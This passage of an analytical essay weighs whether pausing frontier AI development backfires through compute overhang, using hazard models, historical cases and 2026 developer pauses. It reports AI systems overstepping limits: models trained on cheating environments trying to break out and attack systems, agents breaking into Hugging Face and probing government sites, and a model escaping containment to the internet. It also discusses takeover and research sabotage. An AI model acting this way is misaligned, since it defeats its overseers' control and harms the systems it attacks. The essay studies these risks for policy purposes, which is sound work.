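Belrose's estimates of the dangers explain part of the disagreement. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%, and worried more that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause would become a tyranny. Her second concern was a fast takeoff. If the risk from misaligned AI is that small, a pause can lower it by at most two percentage points, and even modest side effects could outweigh the benefit.

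*Against “argument from overhang risk”* describes more time before strong models exist as the direct effect of a pause, and less time with those models as a side effect. The author thinks the direct effect should be presumed larger until somebody has worked through the details, but grants that side effects are sometimes larger. Critics would have to show that the rebound would be fast enough for developers to reach a given level of capability knowing less about safety than they would have without the pause.

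In Gan's example, a leader that doesn't pause has done 18 months of safety research by the end of takeoff. With a one-year pause at the start, it has done 23.2 months, 12 during the pause and 11.2 afterwards. It has also done more months of research by the time it reaches each capability level along the way. If all months are equally useful, the pause leaves the leader ahead on safety despite the faster rise afterwards.

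Belrose argues that months with weaker models and months with stronger ones are not equally useful. After the pause, the leader spends 2.1 months in the upper half of the capability scale instead of 2.9. It therefore gains about six months with weaker models and loses about 0.8 with stronger ones. This would be a net loss only if the leader learned more than seven times as much in a month with the stronger models as in a month with the weaker ones.

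The objection is stronger if researchers learn little during the pause. They may run out of useful experiments if they study one unchanging model for a year. If they learn less than about 56% as much in a month of the pause as in an ordinary month, the leader finishes takeoff knowing less about safety than if it had never paused. This could happen if the leader gives all its compute to customers. Gan assumes it would then learn at half its usual rate, which would leave it with the equivalent of 17.2 months of research instead of 18. If the leader instead moves its capability research compute to safety, Gan assumes it learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual, and the objection fails by a wide margin.

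OpenAI once cited the overhang as a reason to build very capable AI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was for such AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang", and that slow improvement would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

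The success of early models attracted the money for far more chips, whereas this argument assumes that chips accumulate at much the same rate whether or not AI succeeds. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Starting early used some of the spare compute of 2023, but it also helped create the much larger stock that a pause would now leave unused.

By November 2026, OpenAI's position had changed considerably. It had endorsed the July statement on pacing and, according to Fortune, taken steps to pause training.

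Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that in many of the cases it models, it is best to reach very advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. But Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Gan notes that he lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Bostrom also thinks a later pause can be worth more, because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan's model can estimate how much the timing of a pause matters.

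A pause could also change the direction of research. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* thought that today's language models were unusually easy to instruct and monitor because much of their reasoning is in ordinary language, and that a limit on large language models might lead developers to another kind of AI that is harder to align. The reader also thought developers might instead put more effort into building agents from existing models, whose reasoning people can still follow. The essay's author doubted that the leading labs were overlooking a much better approach that a pause would lead them to find.

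### State hazard and step hazard

These arguments rest on speed being dangerous, but they include no estimate of how dangerous it is. Gan's model gives a way to add up the risks. In the model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the chance of this happening in a given month if it has not happened already.

To get the risk over a longer period, Gan adds the monthly hazards together. Twelve months at 0.01 each give a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during that year is

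P = 1 − e^(−H),

which is about 11%. It is slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe in March makes the hazard in April irrelevant. The difference matters more when H is large. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% for a takeoff at full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.386. Halving H would reduce the probability to 50%.

The hazard in any month combines state hazard, from having a model in use, and step hazard, from creating a stronger one. Before counting any protection from safety research, Gan's formula is

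hazard = h + k × speed,

where h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month.

Suppose a leader takes two months to cross a short stretch of the capability scale. The state hazard is 0.02 a month, and the step hazard for the whole stretch is 0.04. The crossing therefore adds 0.04 of state hazard and 0.04 of step hazard, for a total of 0.08. If the leader goes twice as fast, the crossing takes one month and adds only 0.02 of state hazard. The step hazard stays at 0.04, so the total falls to 0.06.

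Going faster makes the stretch safer here only because Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed.

### A pause that teaches nothing

To separate the effect of speed from the benefits of safety research, Gan considers the extreme case in which safety research produces no knowledge at all. The leader stops, waits while its compute grows, and resumes with models that are no safer than before. It takes the same steps as it would have without the pause, so step hazard doesn't change. State hazard changes in two ways:

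ΔH = D × h(F₀) − ∫ h(F) × τ(F) × s(F) dF.

The first term is the exposure the leader adds by waiting. F₀ is the capability at which it stops, and D is the length of the pause in months. The second term is the exposure the leader avoids by moving faster afterwards. For each later level F, τ(F) is the number of months a leader at full speed would spend per unit of capability, and s(F) is the share of that time the extra compute saves. The integral adds up these savings from F₀ to the end of takeoff.

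For a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, the share saved is

s = 1 / (2^(t/12) + 1),

where t is how many months a leader at full speed would have taken to reach that level. The leader saves half the time at the first levels, where it moves at twice its normal speed, and 26% at the last, where it moves at about 1.35 times normal.

The paused model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so 12 months of waiting add 0.0282 to H. Moving faster afterwards subtracts 0.201. H therefore falls by 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213. This pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to 70.3%, even though nobody learns anything from it.

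The pause improves safety because the leader spends 12 more months with a weak model and about 6.8 fewer months with stronger ones, whose average state hazard is more than ten times as high. The whole benefit comes from catch-up growth, which critics of pausing fear. A leader that slows down without stopping doesn't get this benefit. In one of Gan's examples, a permanent limit on research compute stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30, so the leader spends longer at every capability level. If the leader learns nothing from safety research, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

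The result depends heavily on when the pause starts. Starting later barely changes the exposure saved afterwards, but it increases the exposure added by waiting, because the leader is holding a more dangerous model. A one-year pause that starts 12.8 months into takeoff adds as much exposure as it saves. Later pauses raise the risk, by 7.7 points if they start at month 15. If takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, but a pause doesn't become harmful unless it starts after month 30.

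The result also depends on the steep rise in state hazard, which increases about 250-fold in Gan's values between the start and end of takeoff. If the hazard were the same at every level, the pause would add 5.2 months of exposure and risk would rise. The model also excludes any danger after takeoff ends, on the assumption that AI which surpasses top experts while still under control can help make its successors safe. But bringing that AI into use might be the most dangerous part, in which case the calculation leaves out much of the risk.

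The AI Futures Project's 75% is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which puts the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. In the model, the pause removes about an eighth of the cumulative hazard, whatever the total is. That would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points if it started at 25%, and by about 1.2 if it started at 10%.

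### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan acknowledges that the result would change if doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger from taking steps. This condition comes from the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who study in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) whether faster technological progress makes human extinction, or an equally permanent disaster, more likely. They assume that the monthly danger from developing new technology is proportional to speed^ζ, where the exponent ζ (zeta) describes how sensitive the danger is to speed.

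A faster developer spends fewer months on each unit of progress, so the danger per unit is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as Gan assumes, speed doesn't change this danger. Faster progress makes each unit safer if ζ is less than 1 and more dangerous if ζ is more than 1. If ζ is 2, the danger per unit is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed in the earlier example would raise the step hazard from 0.04 to 0.08. The state hazard would fall from 0.04 to 0.02, and the total would rise from 0.08 to 0.10.

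Neither Gan nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate how large ζ must be to reverse the benefit of the pause, but a new calculation with Gan's equations can show it. Step hazard makes up half of the total in this paper and in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, so it contributes 0.693 to H at full speed. After a one-year pause, the leader moves at least 1.35 times as fast as normal at every level. If ζ is 2, step hazard grows by at least 35%, or 0.245, which is more than the 0.173 that the pause saved.

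The full increase in step hazard is somewhat larger, because the leader moves faster than 1.35 times normal at all but the last level. If each level has the weight that Gan's hazard function gives it, step hazard grows by 41%, or 0.287, and the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 77.7%.

With a smaller ζ of 1.5, the danger per unit of progress rises with the square root of speed. Step hazard then grows by only 0.131, less than the pause removes, so the probability of catastrophe falls to 73.9%. The break-even ζ is about 1.64, which means that a one-year pause with no learning raises the risk only if doubling the speed makes each unit of progress at least 56% more dangerous.

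The same calculation gives the following probabilities of catastrophe for other lengths of pause, compared with 75% without a pause. Each pause starts at the beginning of takeoff, and the leader learns nothing from it.

| Length of pause | Danger per unit of progress doesn't depend on speed (ζ = 1) | Rises with the square root of speed (ζ = 1.5) | Rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
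| 6 months | 72.7% | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| 12 months | 70.3% | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| 24 months | 65.4% | 75.5% | 85.4% |

For a six-month pause, the risk stays within about two points of where it started in all three cases, so the sensitivity to speed hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a two-year pause, because the leader resumes at four times its normal speed. Overhangs are therefore a much more serious worry for long pauses, at least when they end all at once. The two-year figures are also less reliable, because it is doubtful that a leader could use so much extra compute so quickly.

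The equal split between the two kinds of hazard is also an assumption. If state hazard made up more than about 62% of the total, a one-year pause would lower the risk even with ζ at 2.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but there are good reasons to think it is above 1. Some safety work takes a certain amount of time regardless of budget. Testers need weeks with a model to find its unusual failures, and some problems appear only after many people have used it. A developer that trains new models twice as often has to shorten this work or skip some of it. If it trains them as often as before but makes each one a bigger advance, its staff know less about each new model beforehand.

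There are also reasons to think a faster rise would not cancel the safety gained. The leader resumes with more chips, which it can use for testing as well as training, and its AI can run many of the tests. It may also have spent the pause building tests and monitoring systems that work for several generations of models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a similar distinction in biology between monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which protects against many risky experiments at once, and protective equipment, which every laboratory needs. Safety measures that cover many experiments or models at once require no more resources when progress is fast.

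Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally favour faster progress, because standing still prolongs the exposure if existing technology is already dangerous, and because a society becomes willing to spend more on safety as it grows richer. Their revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". They also find that good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because a sensible planner responds to the added danger with more protection. A company trying to regain a lead over its rivals may not respond that way.

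Trammell and Aschenbrenner state an exception to this broader argument, which is that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if the hazard is "strictly convex" in their rate, meaning here that ζ is above 1. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, quotes this exception but still overstates the argument, taking the paper to mean that risk is "not eliminated by waiting" and that people have to outrun it. The paper is also about technology as a whole over a very long future. Its argument for speed depends partly on advances such as vaccines, which make the world safer as they arrive, and a pause by one AI developer would delay only some of these advances.

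### What the leader learns while it waits

Imagining a pause that produces no safety knowledge is a useful way to test the overhang argument, but most supporters of a pause want time for safety research. In the model, this research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures the stock in units of log-hazard, so adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves every later hazard.

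How fast the stock grows is the most important unknown in the model. Gan derives the rate from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan models that regime as a one-year pause in which compute stands still, so there is no catch-up growth afterwards. For the probability to fall that far, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of later hazard. A year of it removes 64%, which reduces the hazard after the pause from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40% probability of catastrophe.

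The effects of speed alone are small by comparison. The year of research reduces H by 0.875, about three times the extra step hazard that the faster pace would cause when ζ is 2. This comparison is rough, because a leader that moves faster after the pause also has less time to learn along the way.

Two of Gan's simulations show how much the faster rise reduces the safety gained when that lost time is counted. In both, compute keeps growing, and the leader moves its capability research compute to safety during a one-year pause. If the leader then develops AI at its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If it resumes at the higher speed that its extra compute allows, the probability falls to 20%. The second pause also starts six weeks later than the first, which may explain part of the difference, so the faster rise cancels at most about 5 of the 60 percentage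 points gained by pausing.

These simulations still assume that ζ is 1. But after a one-year pause, the leader never moves at more than twice its normal speed, so if ζ were 2, step hazard would at most double at any level. Even if all the remaining hazard doubled, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 36%, which is less than half the probability without the pause.

The margin is much smaller if safety research is unproductive. At a quarter of the productivity that Gan assumes, the best-timed pause of this kind leaves a risk of about 54%. Doubling the remaining hazard would raise that to 79%, slightly worse than not pausing. The 79% is an upper bound, because the leader moves at nearly twice its normal speed only at first, when there is less danger. Still, a pause is most likely to backfire when safety research is unproductive and danger rises steeply with speed.

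Bostrom's point about timing also matters only in some circumstances. Under Gan's usual assumptions, a one-year pause with safety research works best at the start of takeoff. This remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, because an early pause protects against more of the danger. Waiting helps if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones. The best time to start is then about nine months into takeoff, when a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 at the start.

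A leader that waits for better models to study therefore gains about three points in the case most favourable to waiting, and it risks waiting too long. In a version of the model without compute growth, a short pause with ordinary safety research becomes harmful if it starts after month 15.9, because the leader's AI is already dangerous by then and new knowledge can prevent little further danger. Moving more compute to safety during the pause delays that date by less than a month.

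## Evidence from other technologies and from the pauses of 2026

Gan's figures for growth after a pause come from equations, because no leading AI developer has stopped for a year. The only empirical evidence comes from the history of other technologies and a few short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### A search for overhangs elsewhere

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written in late 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had jumped ahead after an interruption. He wanted cases comparable to a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that is then completely lifted. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to stop its progress while an important input kept improving, as engines might for vehicles or steel for large structures. Heninger excluded pauses in which engineers got stuck, since those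 involve no policy.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend, and planned to investigate the cause wherever this pattern appeared. The first collection, AI Impacts' Discontinuous Progress Investigation, contains 21 case studies, most of which track only a technology's record performance. The second, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, has 135 entries, most of which give average cost and quantity produced over time. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully permitted.

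The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers had little access to them until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. After the 1963 record, speeds rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Heninger points out that few people put much money into land speed records. If more had been at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the rise would have been smoother.

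The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang, because performance stalled and then returned fully to its old trend. But the cause was technical. The delayed generation of cable needed three major design changes to work at the same time, while most generations needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists reached the limits of one design and invented another.

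Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, seemed a promising case for finding an overhang because industrial methods improved a lot in those years and other countries went on producing alcohol. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

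A reader then suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, which nearly ended battleship construction, as a test case. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy, and perhaps for Italy's, but not for those of the other great powers. A naval specialist persuaded Heninger that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Another difficulty is that the United States built ships quickly in the 1940s because it was at war. The reader replied that carrier aircraft had kept improving while shipyards were quiet, so an important input had accumulated. It is hard to tell how much of the surge came from the war and how much from the improved aircraft. The same problem could arise with AI, since a country that ends a pause because a rival is about to overtake it will probably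 also spend more.

Heninger concluded that overhangs of this kind are uncommon, and that AI progress after a ban would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. One suggested reason is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments that combine DNA from different sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the ban with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules have remained tighter than they were before 1974. A ban may also drive away investors and skilled people, or weaken demand for the industry's inputs.

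Nuclear power illustrates how little people expect to gain when a restriction ends. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect the roughly millionfold drop that the old trend would have produced had it continued.

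### How much the search can settle

A reader raised the main objection on the AI Impacts blog. In most technologies, progress depends on research into the technology itself, so little overhang builds up while that research is stopped. AI progress may instead depend mostly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier developers pause.

The land speed record supports this objection. Cars needed better engines to go faster, and governments paid to develop those engines for aircraft. The one clear jump that Heninger found was therefore in a technology that relied on a much larger industry for its main input. AI is only partly like that, since its largest training runs have grown mostly because developers spent more, not because chips got cheaper. AI developers are also major buyers of chips, while racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

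The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because few of them can have involved an outside interruption during which inputs kept growing. Heninger doesn't count how many did. Among the interruptions the study describes in detail, the land speed record is the only reasonably clean test, and it did show catch-up growth. Prohibition lacks the necessary cost data, and the rules on DNA experiments and nuclear power were never fully lifted. The study is therefore good evidence that a ban followed by a full release is rare, but weak evidence about how fast progress would be after one.

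Heninger's explanations also fit a company's voluntary pause poorly. The company can resume whenever it likes, without persuading a legislature to repeal a law, and few investors or researchers would leave over a pause of several weeks. The study concerns whole technologies stopping, so it has little bearing on a leader that stops while its rivals continue. A pause of a few months would also be hard to see in data with about one point a year.

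### Five pauses in 2026

The pauses by leading developers are more directly relevant, but all of them have been short, and most stopped only one kind of work.

| Start (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
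| Around August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Up to 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the April freeze. The company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

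Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, behaving worse than any of the public models Anthropic tested. This suggests that a month of repairs can improve safety a good deal. Some of the repairs probably also made training more productive, since a model learns little that is useful from a broken task.

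The summer pauses followed security incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. By 31 August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning.

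OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model escaped a restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, says that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the escape. It may have been shorter, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a decision to pause that was made about five days after the escape.

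This pause was short but unusually broad. It stopped OpenAI's training runs, and because models need tools to run code and carry out experiments, the company also lost its best models' help with research. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided the same week not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, though that decision concerned a finished model rather than training.

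None of these pauses was long enough to produce a visible jump. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5% in two weeks and 17% in six. Ordinary variation between successive models would hide gains of that size.

The developers also returned to work under tighter rules, much as biologists did after Asilomar. OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training. In August it had estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. For that work, the increase outweighs two weeks' growth in chips, so OpenAI may well have resumed slightly slower than before. KSL reported in late October that METR and Redwood Research had still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

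### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's delay from November to January is the longest of these pauses and the only one with a published estimate of its effect on dangerous capabilities. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the training run further if necessary.

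Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that included alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers the new model's pretraining, not all of the company's research and development.

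Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, six weeks would be half of its lead.

The AI Futures Project's estimate seems very different. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which the group thinks is slightly too low. For comparison, it would expect a delay of about two to four weeks if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for capability research throughout takeoff.

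The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use methods and chips that weren't available in November. If compute quadruples and efficiency triples each year, a run of the same length that starts six weeks later gets about a third more effective compute. The model will be late, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

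Anthropic mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers in the weeks before the later one is ready. The estimated delay of two to three days makes sense if Anthropic's research runs roughly 5% to 7% slower for those six weeks than it would have with the earlier model.

In Gan's equation, if a leader stops all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff while its compute keeps growing, takeoff ends about 15 days late. The delay is only two or three days in the other model, where research continues during the pause. The models differ in other ways, but the continued research probably explains most of the difference in delay.

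Amodei and Lifland could therefore both be right, because Amodei is counting weeks on a single model's schedule and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. If Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic also loses less of its lead than Amodei implies. The delay would give Anthropic six weeks to secure and prepare its next model while giving up little of that lead, but it wouldn't slow AI down much.

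The estimate is a forecast that nobody will be able to check directly. Dangerous capabilities of the kind in the model haven't arrived yet, and when they do, we won't be able to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started in November. Giving the answer in days can still make sense, even though forecasts of takeoff differ by many months. Two simulations that share the same assumptions can give a reasonable estimate of the difference between them even if both have the wrong dates.

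The larger uncertainty is whether the model represents research correctly. If the next generation of AI models is far better at research than the current one, six weeks without it will delay progress by more than a few days. Moving 100 people to safety work would add to the delay. On the other hand, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay could be even smaller. Another commenter thought a fake pause was unlikely because an employee would probably expose it after such a public statement.

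### What rivals did in the meantime

When OpenAI announced its summer pause in August, Anthropic did not promise to match it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the July incidents. The two pauses probably overlapped, but neither company announced its pause when it began. Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing firms includes the same kind of delay. This delay makes reactions hard to detect, since a company can't respond to a pause it doesn't know about.

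Anthropic also kept releasing models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives 1 September as the release date of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two weeks after OpenAI said its largest run was on hold. The releases are weak evidence that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, because it had almost certainly started work on both models before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic seems more likely to have kept to its schedule than to have sped up.

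Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July statement on pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

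The US government did not turn the pauses into a general slowdown. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. His reason was that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

One commenter on Anthropic's November delay thought OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI by waiting until January, although OpenAI's problems would not have slowed Google or the Chinese labs.

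## Ways of pausing that leave a smaller overhang

The designers of a pause can choose which work it stops and how it ends, and these choices partly determine the size of the overhang. Soon after the July statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project drafted four designs for the US government: a full stop, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a waiting period before companies may use new models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group suggested starting with the full stop, which needs the least preparation, and moving to the others as regulators learned to enforce them.

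### A full stop

In the simplest design, companies may use their chips only to serve customers and must leave the rest idle. They can't train models, run experiments or use AI agents for their own research, so they discover few new methods. But their stock of chips keeps growing, which is why the leader in Gan's example resumes at twice its normal speed after a one-year stop.

The AI Futures Project sees two gaps in this design. Companies could prepare training data in advance, unless regulators enforced a ban on buying AI-generated data. Human engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run, though probably more slowly than usual, because most recent savings came from distillation, which requires training.

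A full stop also leaves safety researchers without compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt them, but this would make the rule harder to enforce. The group treats the full stop as a stopgap.

### Minimum shares of compute

The second design lets some capability research continue. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70% of computing power goes to customers, 25% to safety research, and the remaining 5% to capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies check these shares.

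Companies would have to publish most of their safety research, so any capability work hidden in it would also benefit their competitors. But too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to be working.

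In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a single cap on capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting arrangement.

A cap of this kind leaves a smaller overhang than a full stop, because the leader uses part of each month's new compute as it arrives. Suppose the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research, and a rule cuts that share to 10% for the first two years of takeoff. In Gan's equations, when the rule lapses, the leader would move about 1.7 times as fast as it would have at the same capability without the rule, compared with four times as fast after a two-year full stop.

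Capping research compute at a fixed amount slows the leader more while the rule is in force than capping it at a share of the company's compute, but it leaves a larger overhang. If research compute had to stay at 10% of what the company had when the rule began, the leader would move about 2.5 times as fast once a two-year rule lapsed.

The main weakness of a constant share is that it slows the leader mostly early in takeoff. In the same equations, a permanent 10% cap stretches takeoff from 18 months to about 28, but the leader spends less than one of those ten extra months in the upper half of the capability scale. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

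Very small shares would also be hard to enforce. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If this means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company with a 5% allowance could secretly use 11%, which would make its research almost 1.5 times as fast under Gan's square-root rule. With a 15% allowance, the same amount of hidden compute would make research only about 1.2 times as fast.

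A government could avoid creating an overhang by taking the extra compute for safety research from customers and leaving capability research alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the government limits how much service customers may lose and moves more of the compute to safety early on. Under the same limit, the best rule in the paper that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so there is no catch-up growth, but governments and the public get no extra time to prepare.

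### A waiting period for new models

Under the third design, companies can train new models but must wait before using them for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested a wait of nine months. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days.

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these waits would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that matches top experts in nearly all white-collar work.

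| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI at top-expert level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone is delayed by more than the length of the wait because the effects compound. Researchers have to work with an older model, so they finish the next one later, and then have to wait before using that one too. Modeled the same way, Anthropic's six-week delay to a single pretraining run has a much smaller effect because it happens only once.

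These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

When researchers must wait before using each new model, the overhang consists of finished models they can't yet use. It stays limited because each model becomes available when its wait ends. If a government abolished a nine-month wait overnight, researchers would suddenly have AI help that was nine months more advanced, but they would have been using their chips and new methods all along. Under a permanent ban on using any model newer than a certain date, the overhang would grow for as long as the ban lasted.

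The wait has the largest effect if takeoff is fast. Nine months is half of an 18-month takeoff, but only a small part of one that lasts a decade. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly will therefore accept the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect. The public would also probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them, and AI would take longer to gain the ability to sabotage the research that produces its successors.

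### A ceiling on risk

In the fourth design, several outside organisations estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible loss of control, and the government requires the average estimate to stay below a ceiling. The other designs limit the inputs to AI research, which reduces the danger only indirectly.

In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies may each run an average risk of about 1% a month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit, but thinks companies might find even this limit extremely hard to meet.

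A ceiling on risk could limit catch-up growth directly. If a company wanted to use a year's worth of stored chips and methods all at once, risk assessors could count the jump itself as a danger and refuse to allow it. The ceiling would also allow faster progress whenever a company could show that such progress was safe, so the company wouldn't have to store all its new chips and methods.

The AI Futures Project hopes that companies would agree to use safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. This could still leave an algorithmic overhang. If the agreement collapsed, companies could go back to the more efficient methods and get up to ten times as much from the same chips.

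### The dispute over which design is best

The AI Futures Project called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it would need more preparation and might be hard to run well. Four months later, in a post on the group's blog titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argued against relying on a similar system, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it.

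Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgments under pressure from companies, and might approve dangerous work. Westover also thinks the system would act too late, because a company that hadn't yet built a dangerous model could go on discovering methods for building one, and others could steal those methods.

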